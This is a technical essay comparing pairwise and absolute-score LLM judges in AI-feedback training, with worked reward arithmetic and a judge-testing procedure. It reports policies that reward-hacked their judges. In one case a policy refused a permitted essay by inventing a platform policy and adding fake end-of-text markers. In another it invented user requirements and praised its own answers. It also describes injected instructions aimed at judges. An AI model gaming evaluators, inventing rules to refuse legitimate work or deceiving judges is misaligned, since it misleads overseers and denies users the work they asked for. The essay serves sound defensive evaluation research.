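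The reward model can also have weaknesses that the judge lacks. Lee and colleagues point out that it usually learns from answers written by the initial policy. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the labelled ones, so the reward model may give a high score to a trick the judge would have rejected, because none of the labelled answers used it. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model. They found that training reward models against several kinds of attack reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without giving better answers.

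*Constitutional AI* reports an early case of this. Policies that trained for too long added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts, although nobody had deliberately introduced the phrase.

When the judge reasoned before choosing, the same work restricted its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The researchers did this because the judge was overconfident and its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, but the restriction also limits the damage from a manipulated comparison. A label of 95% trains the reward model towards a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, while a label of 60% trains it towards a gap of only 0.41. The restriction weakens correct verdicts just as much as manipulated ones.

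### Scores turned into chosen and rejected answers

Other pipelines start with scores and turn them into pairs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used a pool of 17 models to generate four answers to each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers turned these ratings into 340,025 pairs, which they used to train a reward model.

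GPT-4 saw all four answers in one prompt, so this wasn't strictly single-answer scoring. It judged each answer separately only when writing a critique and giving an overall score.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to pure absolute scoring. Its model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one separately from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged three scores per answer, labelled the answer with the highest average "chosen" and the one with the lowest "rejected", and dropped the prompt if the two averages were equal. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model without a separate reward model.

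In the example with four answers, correct scores would produce a useful pair, with the 7 chosen and the 4 rejected. The inflated score makes the worst answer the chosen one and one of the 6s the rejected one, and leaves the best answer out of the training data. A pipeline that used every pair with unequal scores would get five correct pairs from the correct scores, but the one inflated score would make three of those five wrong.

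Choosing the highest score also makes the pipeline more likely to select manipulated answers. If 1% of answers contain the self-praise, about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, compared with about 4% of groups of four. The pipeline then selects that answer whenever the self-praise earns it the highest score.

A score of 7.1 would have been enough to make the worst answer the chosen one, because the pair doesn't record the size of the lead.

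#### An error that reached a real chatbot

Wrong scores have already entered training data by accident. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found that some UltraFeedback answers had high overall scores even though they were plainly poor and GPT-4's written critiques of them were strongly negative. These answers had become "chosen" examples in the training data for Zephyr, an open chatbot. There were about 2,000 problematic examples, according to an update by the user dvilasuero in the documentation for Notus, a model trained on the corrected data.

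Argilla rebuilt the UltraFeedback pairs from the four separate ratings. The errors had been hard to notice because the label "chosen" doesn't show why an answer won. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a widely used version of the dataset that reduces all four ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.

#### What newer pipelines do

Some newer pipelines use comparison at this stage. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects two answers to each prompt and has a large model compare them. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a model compares its own answers with each other while seeing a reference answer from DeepSeek-V3, and the resulting labels are used directly for DPO. These models scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 higher on Arena-Hard than models trained without references. Both benchmarks rely on LLM judges, so the gains could partly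 come from answers that appeal to judges.

DPO removes the separate reward model but not single-answer scoring. It implicitly gives each answer the reward

β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

where β is a constant. This reward depends on one answer, even though the training labels come in pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a further risk when a model judges its own answers during training. If its judging doesn't improve along with its answers, its feedback stops being useful and reward hacking follows. A method called Meta-Rewarding addresses this by training the model to judge as well as to answer.

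### Scores and win rates as rewards

A pipeline can also skip the stored labels and use the judge's verdict directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues tested an early version in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the expected score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, became the reward. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred its summaries to those from a pipeline that had a same-size judge but also used a reward model. Using the judge directly avoids an outdated reward model, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The experiment measured ordinary quality and didn't test for such weaknesses.

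Many recent pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages for the four answers under different rewards. With win rates, an answer's reward is the share of the other three answers it beats, and the two answers that scored 6 each get half a win against the other.

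| Reward | First 6 | Second 6 | The 7 | Self-praising answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores (6, 6, 7, 4) | +0.23 | +0.23 | +1.15 | −1.61 |
| Inflated scores (6, 6, 7, 10) | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.15 | +1.68 |
| Win rates, trick fails | 0 | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| Win rates, trick beats every answer | −0.94 | −0.94 | +0.47 | +1.41 |

The inflated score raises the average to 7.25, so the best honest answer, which scored 7, is now below average, and training makes it slightly less likely. One manipulated score changes the training signal for all four answers. With win rates, a manipulated answer that beats every rival still gets the largest reward, but the answer that scored 7 keeps a positive advantage because it beats both answers that scored 6.

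With normalisation, no advantage in a group of four can exceed √3, or about 1.73, however high the score. Normalisation also makes modest inflation almost as valuable as larger inflation. Raising the last answer's score to 8 instead of 10 would still give it an advantage of +1.51.

#### When every answer reaches the maximum

Suppose training continues until all four answers contain the trick and score 10. Every reward now equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and software normally adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it. The policy learns nothing more from that prompt, but it keeps the trick because the group contains no answer without it for comparison.

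Expected scores rarely match exactly, which creates a different problem. Scores of 9.97, 9.98, 9.98 and 9.99 produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A gap of 0.02 points therefore affects training as much as a complete win or loss would under the win-rate reward.

A pairwise judge can still pick winners when every answer uses the trick. If the trick helps each answer equally, its effects cancel out and other differences decide the result, which might let quality matter again. But an answer without the trick would lose to the others, so the trick could persist. Since win rates within a group always average ½, developers also need an outside opponent to tell whether the policy is improving.

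### Training as a search for weaknesses

An attacker who wants a particular answer to win has to get it included among the answers being judged. That's difficult in the *Constitutional AI* pipeline, where the developer's own model writes the answers that the AI labels. It's easier in UltraFeedback, because its answers came from many organisations' models. A model that wrote in a style that GPT-4 rated highly could have supplied more than its share of the chosen answers.

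A model can find the same weaknesses during training, without an attacker, and can try far more variations than the 25 rounds per question in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. The largest text experiment on this problem ran for up to 1,200 training steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the judge evaluated at least 1.2 million answers in the longest run.

A habit learned in training can also appear in almost everything the policy writes, whereas an attacker's phrase affects only the answers that contain it.

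### Policies that fooled both kinds of judge

That experiment comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the trusted judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its verdicts. They then used the smaller judges' rewards to train three policies with GRPO, eight answers at a time. After training, gpt-oss-120b judged the policies' answers to see whether the gains were real.

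Most of the experiment used absolute scores from 0 to 9. When the small judges gave a score immediately, most policies learned to get scores close to 9. As judged by gpt-oss-120b, the answers improved at first and then became much worse. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

Giving the judge a detailed rubric for each prompt didn't solve the problem either. With rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), but policies trained with it still learned to hack the reward. A judge that agrees with a trusted one on ordinary answers may therefore still fail on the answers that training produces.

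#### A refusal that earned top marks

Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to work much better. The policies trained with them also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. The scores improved slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose sharply.

The researchers read the answers and found out why. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused to write it and claimed that a platform policy banned such essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy prohibiting exactly what the user had requested. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer a 9. The researchers checked more than 100 examples and found the same strategy throughout.

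The judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative answers. The researchers changed its wording and structure several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it.

The trick also worked in pairwise comparison. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave the policy a score of 89.6%, close to the 92.4% for OpenAI's much stronger o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored 39.1%. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge.

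#### Training against a pairwise judge

The researchers then repeated the experiment with pairwise judges, using one policy and one size of judge. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other seven in its group. Training this way took about six times as long as training with scores, so they didn't run a larger test.

The pattern was the same. A judge that chose immediately led to severe reward hacking, while a judge that reasoned first led to a policy whose answers gpt-oss-120b judged favorably. That policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores include the benchmark's style correction. Without it, the policy won more than 95% of the time.

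This policy had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met and the rival answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and marked the rival down for missing them. The policy also added false end-of-text markers and repeatedly praised its own answer.

The experiment shows that using comparisons throughout, with no reward model, isn't enough to prevent manipulation. But the jump from 39.1% to 86.2% on hard prompts doesn't prove that a pairwise judge is easier to exploit than a scoring judge. The pairwise judge was larger, with 8 billion parameters compared with the scoring judge's 4 billion. Arena-Hard-V2 also uses comparisons, so the policy trained with the pairwise judge had trained in the format of the test.

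### Where pairwise rewards worked better

Pairwise rewards worked better in two other experiments. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to write in Chinese. In one run, the rewards came from a conventional reward model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs. In the other, they came from a pairwise judge that critiqued two answers together before deciding which was better.

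In the second run, the pipeline picked one answer from each group at random as the reference. Answers that beat it earned +1 and the rest earned −1. If one of the 6s in the earlier example were the reference, the 7 and the self-praising answer would each earn +1, so the inflated 10 would bring no extra reward. The researchers also discarded prompts on which nearly all the answers won or nearly all lost. This would remove many groups in which a manipulated answer was the reference and beat almost all the others.

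| Measure | Reward model | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Judge's accuracy on everyday writing | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained policy's score on the researchers' test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained policy's score on WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Share of the average answer spent justifying itself | 22% | 4% |

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model on fixed tests, but the policy trained with it did better on the researchers' own test. The policy trained with the reward model sometimes wrote gibberish, yet it got the highest WritingBench score of the models compared. WritingBench, a public benchmark, seems to have had the same weakness as the reward model.

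The reward model was trained on pairwise comparisons, so its failure fits the earlier point that pairwise labels don't protect a model that scores single answers. But the two runs also differed in their training algorithms, the judges' training data and whether the judge wrote a critique, so the format may not explain all of the difference in results.

The human evaluation was less decisive, because the difference it found could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a starting model that had already learned to write from examples. On 166 prompts, people preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge 28 times and the version trained with the reward model 18 times, and rated the two versions equal on the other 120.

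#### The same scores, used as win rates

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a more informative control, though it trained an image generator instead of a language model. When the generator was rewarded with scores from UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and image quality collapsed after about 160 steps. Rewarding the generator with win rates from a pairwise judge avoided both problems.

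To find out whether the judge or the type of reward made the difference, they also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. Each image kept its score, but its reward became the share of other images it outscored.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 |

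The conversion greatly reduced the darkening, which supports the idea that win rates make training more stable. But most of the measured gain came from switching to a different judge. The conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84-point improvement on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25-point improvement on GenEval.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to GRPO turning tiny score gaps into large advantages. The same can happen with win rates. Scores of 6.01, 6.02, 6.03 and 6.04 become win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which produce the same advantages as the scores after normalisation. The advantages differ when the gaps between scores are uneven, as with 6, 6, 7 and 10. Limiting the effect of an unusually high score may therefore explain more of the benefit than spreading out close scores.

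They also reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This suggests that training can tolerate ordinary labelling errors, but it is little evidence about manipulation, because a successful trick wins repeatedly and gives the policy something consistent to learn.

These positive results don't necessarily conflict with the failures in the Meta and Yale experiment. An image generator is much less able than a language model to write false instructions for its judge. Training length also matters, because the strategy of inventing a policy succeeded only after hundreds of steps, so a shorter run could have ended before anyone saw it.

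## Which format should an AI feedback pipeline use?

Neither format resists every kind of manipulation, so the choice depends on which kinds the pipeline will probably face. It also depends on how close in quality the answers usually are, whether anyone needs a pass mark, and how many judge calls the budget allows. The table gives a reasonable first choice for common situations.

| Situation | First choice |
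|---|---|
| Answers differ clearly in quality, and odd added phrases are the main worry | Comparison in both orders |
| Answers are close, and tone or polish is the main worry | Scoring, leaving out tied pairs |
| Each answer has to meet a fixed standard | Scoring, with a reference answer if one exists |
| A program can check the criterion | The program, with a judge for whatever is left |
| Outsiders can insert instructions or see the judge's verdicts | Either format, plus a filter and a second judge model |
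| Many answers per prompt and a small budget | Scoring, or comparison with a few changing references |

### Why the published advice conflicts

Raina and colleagues conclude that replacing scoring with comparison is an effective defence against the most threatening attacks on LLM judges, although it takes more computation. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring for tasks such as instruction-following and correctness. They also advise against binary preferences when one answer is only slightly better than the other.

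Each recommendation suits the kind of attack it was based on. Raina and colleagues' advice suits a prompted judge that faces ready-made phrases, especially if the honest answers are clearly better than manipulated ones. Tripathi and colleagues' advice suits answers of similar quality that differ in tone, where nobody has adjusted the wording in response to the judge's verdicts. A developer who labels several samples from one model is often in the second situation, because the samples tend to resemble each other. A developer who collects answers from outsiders has to worry about both situations.

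Scoring has another advantage for training data when two answers are close in quality. If their scores tie, the pipeline can drop the pair and lose a little data, whereas a comparison decided by tone adds a wrong label. But dropping every tie also discards pairs that comparison could have labeled correctly, since Landesberg found that comparison usually picked the better answer when GPT-5's scores tied.

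Neither recommendation covers an attacker who writes instructions to the judge or keeps revising an answer until it wins. These attacks often succeed against both formats, so the developer needs a defence that doesn't depend on the format. Li and colleagues tested eight defences in RobustJudge's translation task. An LLM that screened each answer for manipulation cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 27%, but it accepted only two-thirds of the clean answers. Splitting the text into unusual tokens cut the rate to 17% but distorted the scores of clean answers much more. Three simple changes to the prompt, such as putting markers around the answer, left the success rate slightly higher than with no defence.

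A training pipeline can generate more answers, so it may be able to throw away a third of its clean ones, which an examiner can't do with students' answers.

### When an answer has to pass on its own

A comparison doesn't show whether the winner is good enough, since one of two toxic answers can still win. Google's *Your mental model for AI testing*, a guide for web developers, illustrates the opposite problem. A judge passes two mottos for a friendly café, "Come get coffee." and "Your morning smile in a cup.", so the developer can't tell which is better. A comparison picks the second for its friendlier tone. Google recommends comparison for choosing between two prompts or two versions of a model.

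Some pipelines have to judge a single answer with no alternative to compare it with. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) deals with a judge that approves or rejects each step of a process as it happens. The method builds pairs from the single items in the training data, so the judge learns from comparisons but still evaluates one item at a time in use. A developer who needs pass-or-fail verdicts can therefore get some of the benefit of comparison during training.

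A pairwise judge can also enforce a pass mark by comparing each new answer with one that only just deserves to pass. The new answer has to win in both presentation orders, which takes two calls instead of one. A general change in the judge's leniency would matter less because it would affect both answers. However, an attacker can study the fixed answer they have to beat.

Pass/fail judges also have a problem with false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor an AI product for schools. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The team then ran each judge several times and flagged an answer only if every run failed it. They also chose a judge model for each task and softened the rubrics. After these changes, 49% of flags were correct, and the judges still caught every case in a set of known severe failures.

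Requiring unanimous failure makes manipulation easier, though. Suppose a trick fools a single run 30% of the time and the runs are independent. A panel of three would then pass the answer 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time, because fooling one run is enough. A team that expects manipulation should add manipulated versions of the severe failures to its test set before adopting this rule.

### What each format costs

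The number of calls depends on how many answers the judge has to rank.

| Method | Calls for N answers | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | N | 16 | 32 |
| Compare each answer with one fixed reference, in both orders | 2N | 32 | 64 |
| Compare all pairs, in both orders | N(N − 1) | 240 | 992 |

Each comparison also takes longer to process because it contains two answers. If the prompt has 500 tokens and each answer has 100, scoring 16 answers takes 9,600 input tokens. Comparing each answer with a fixed reference in both orders takes 22,400, and comparing all pairs in both orders takes 168,000, or 17.5 times as many as scoring.

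*Judging the Judges* reports that one evaluation costs about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, both using the same set of bias corrections. The cheaper judge reached slightly higher agreement, at 71.0% against 69.5%. At $0.001 per call, judging 16 answers to each of 60,000 prompts would cost roughly $960 by scoring, $1,920 with a fixed reference and $14,400 with all pairs.

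Many training pipelines don't need a full ranking. If a pipeline uses only two answers per prompt, comparing them in both orders takes two calls, the same as scoring each once, so the number of calls is hardly a reason to prefer either format. Finding one winner among 16 answers with a knockout tournament takes 15 matches, or 30 calls if each match is judged in both orders. The winner has to beat four opponents, which makes it harder to win by luck, but an answer using a trick that works against any opponent would still win all four matches.

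### One fixed opponent

Comparing each answer with a fixed reference avoids most of the judge calls needed to compare all pairs, and the saving grows with the number of answers. Adding a seventeenth answer later takes two calls, whereas comparing it with all 16 earlier answers would take 32.

The ranking is cruder, however, because a judge that reports only a win, tie or loss against the reference can sort 16 answers into only three levels. The judge's probabilities give a finer ranking, provided the reference is close in quality to the candidates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers with qualities of 1 and 2 beat a reference of quality 1.5 in 38% and 62% of comparisons. Against a reference of quality 6, they win 0.7% and 1.8% of the time, a difference that is hard to tell apart from noise. An excellent answer is therefore a poor reference for ranking mediocre ones, though it is still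 useful as a labelled standard.

The bigger risk is that an attacker can prepare for a single known opponent. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can't see competing answers. That assumption fails if the reference comes from a public model, because anyone can run the same model on likely questions. The attacker can then look for something the reference tends to leave out, add it and present it as essential. They can also exploit cycles in the judge's preferences.

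It isn't clear how much known attacks depend on a fixed reference answer for their success. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, the attacked answers always faced an answer from GPT-4o. Comparing the same edited answers with a second, unfamiliar reference would show how many of the wins carry over. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) treats the null model's high win rates as a sign that comparison-based benchmarks are brittle. But the null model also did well on MT-Bench, where it had no opponent, so a fixed reference can't be the only weakness.

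Developers can keep the reference private, replace it regularly or use several. Comparing 16 answers with three references takes 96 calls, well below the 240 needed to compare every pair of answers in both orders. Developers can also draw the reference at random from the group of answers, as Jia and colleagues did in *Writing-Zero*. Keeping the reference private prevents an outsider from testing answers against it in advance, but gives less protection in training, because a policy can learn from its rewards what beats the reference without reading it.

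### Designs between the two formats

Researchers have tested most of the intermediate designs on ordinary or misleading answers, but only some of them against deliberate attacks.

| Design | Calls for 16 answers | Tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with a reference answer | 16 | Yes, with empty responses, which judges often accepted |
| Separate analysis, then comparison (PRePair) | 49 with one fixed reference, 256 for all pairs | Apparently not, only on misleading answers |
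| Checklist that a program verifies | 0 | Persuasion can't affect the program |
| Checklist that an LLM applies | 16 or more | Yes, in training, where rubrics didn't stop reward hacking |
| All candidates in one prompt | 1 per ordering | Yes, on one small judge with up to 10 candidates |
| Both formats, with disagreements flagged | 48 with one fixed reference | Apparently not |

Scoring with a reference answer is the improvement that needs the least extra compute, since it lengthens the prompt but adds no judge calls. Google suggests reference-based checks for tasks that already have a good answer, such as translation and technical facts. Such checks improved accuracy on LLMBar's misleading answers, but Zhao and colleagues used empty responses to show that a judge can still ignore the reference.

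PRePair has the broadest evidence on ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested 15 judging methods on 25 open models, and PRePair had the highest average accuracy. But it ranked only seventh when they paired each method with the model that suited it best. Less capable models gained more from elaborate methods. An injected instruction might still fool PRePair, because the judge would read it both when writing the critique and when making the comparison.

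Liu and colleagues also found that longer instructions could make a judge worse. With GPT-4o as the judge, a short comparison prompt got 84.5% of LLMBar's misleading pairs right, while the more elaborate prompts from Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval got 78.8%, 75.5% and 70.2%. The choice of model mattered more, since Llama-3.1-8B got 50.9% right with the short prompt. A developer worried about polished but wrong answers may therefore gain more from a better judge than from a new format. But Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for stronger models against injected instructions.

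#### Checklists

A checklist works best when ordinary code can apply it. Google's guide gives the example of an app that writes mottos and chooses colours for a brand. A program can check the format of the output and whether the colours have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, and flattery can't change that ratio. An LLM judges whether the motto suits the brand. Li and colleagues also recommend running code, checking facts and verifying mathematics symbolically where the task allows it.

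Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for instruction-following, but a program could verify the formatting rules in their main test. For rules of that kind, a pipeline doesn't have to choose between scores and comparisons. A policy could still learn to satisfy every rule with an otherwise useless answer, so the pipeline also needs a way to judge the content.

An LLM that applies the checklist can still be manipulated. In October 2026, Google recommended giving each criterion to a separate judge so that neat formatting or good writing would not raise the score for factual accuracy (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). That could help against distractor features, but an injected instruction would reach every judge.

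#### Several candidates at once

Putting all the candidates in one prompt takes only one call to the judge, and RobustJudge's attacked answers came first less often as the group grew. But a judge's preference between two answers can depend on the other answers in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one. This reversed the judge's preference between the other two 7% to 17% of the time, and reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first in the prompt. An attacker who can submit two answers might be able to use one as a decoy, although nobody seems to have tested this.

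#### Using both formats

The original phrases and a confident tone each worked mainly on one format. Running both formats should catch tricks like these, because the scores and the comparison would sometimes favour different answers. The pipeline could then drop the pair or send it to a person.

A sensible rule is for the developer to flag a pair only if the scores favour one answer by a set margin and the comparison favours the other. Counting every tie that a comparison breaks as a disagreement would have flagged more than half of Landesberg's pairs. Expected scores avoid most ties, but without a margin, tiny differences between them will also cause some false alarms.

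This design does little against a trick that works on both formats, as style edits did in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. A second model may therefore be a better use of money than a second format. Maloyan and Namiot found that a vote of seven different models made their attacks much less successful, whereas the benefit of flagging disagreements between formats is still only an inference.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

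Official bodies have started to publish advice on automated evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on its draft practices for testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which covers automated evaluations more broadly, including those graded by an LLM.

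Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with human ratings of 30 to 50 input-output pairs before trusting the judge. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* explains how to supply human ratings for both scores and comparisons. According to Lagonsin, Google also advises measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

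Good agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge will handle manipulated ones. A team can test for that in five steps:

1. Choose about 200 pairs of answers from the pipeline, some close and some clearly different, and have people label the better answer in each. Google's 30 to 50 examples are enough to spot a bad judge but too few to compare formats. With 40 pairs, a flip rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200, it is about 6.
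2. Edit the worse answer in each pair in several ways, using a string of praise words, an instruction to the judge, a more confident tone and heavier formatting. Formatting deserves its own test because *Judging the Judges* found that style, mostly markdown over plain prose, swayed judges far more than the order of the answers did. Include a neutral rewrite and some random text as controls. If attackers will see verdicts, let a program revise the answers against each format too.
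3. Run both formats on the original and edited pairs, with the judge version and prompts that the pipeline will use. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the prompt template alone can change robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Score both answers in each pair, compare them in both orders and repeat the unedited pairs to measure random changes.
4. Convert the scores into preferences and count each tie as half a correct answer. For each format and each kind of edit, report how often the judge prefers the better answer.
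5. Check the accuracy on unedited pairs before choosing a format, since a judge can be hard to manipulate simply because it barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones. If the pipeline uses a pass mark, also count how many bad answers an edit pushes over it.

Suppose the test gives these results for a confident tone:

| Format | Accuracy on unedited pairs | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
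| Comparison | 80% | 65% |
| Scoring | 75% | 67.5% |

Pairwise comparison is the better choice unless more than two-thirds of the pairs contain the edit. The edit lowers comparison's accuracy twice as much as scoring's, but comparison starts out more accurate. If a share x of the pairs contains the edit, overall accuracy is 80 − 15x percent for comparison and 75 − 7.5x percent for scoring, and the two are equal when x is two-thirds.

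For a fixed set of answers, the team can estimate that share by reading a sample. When the verdicts serve as rewards, the share can grow during training as the policy learns which edits earn reward, so the accuracy after the edit should carry much more weight.
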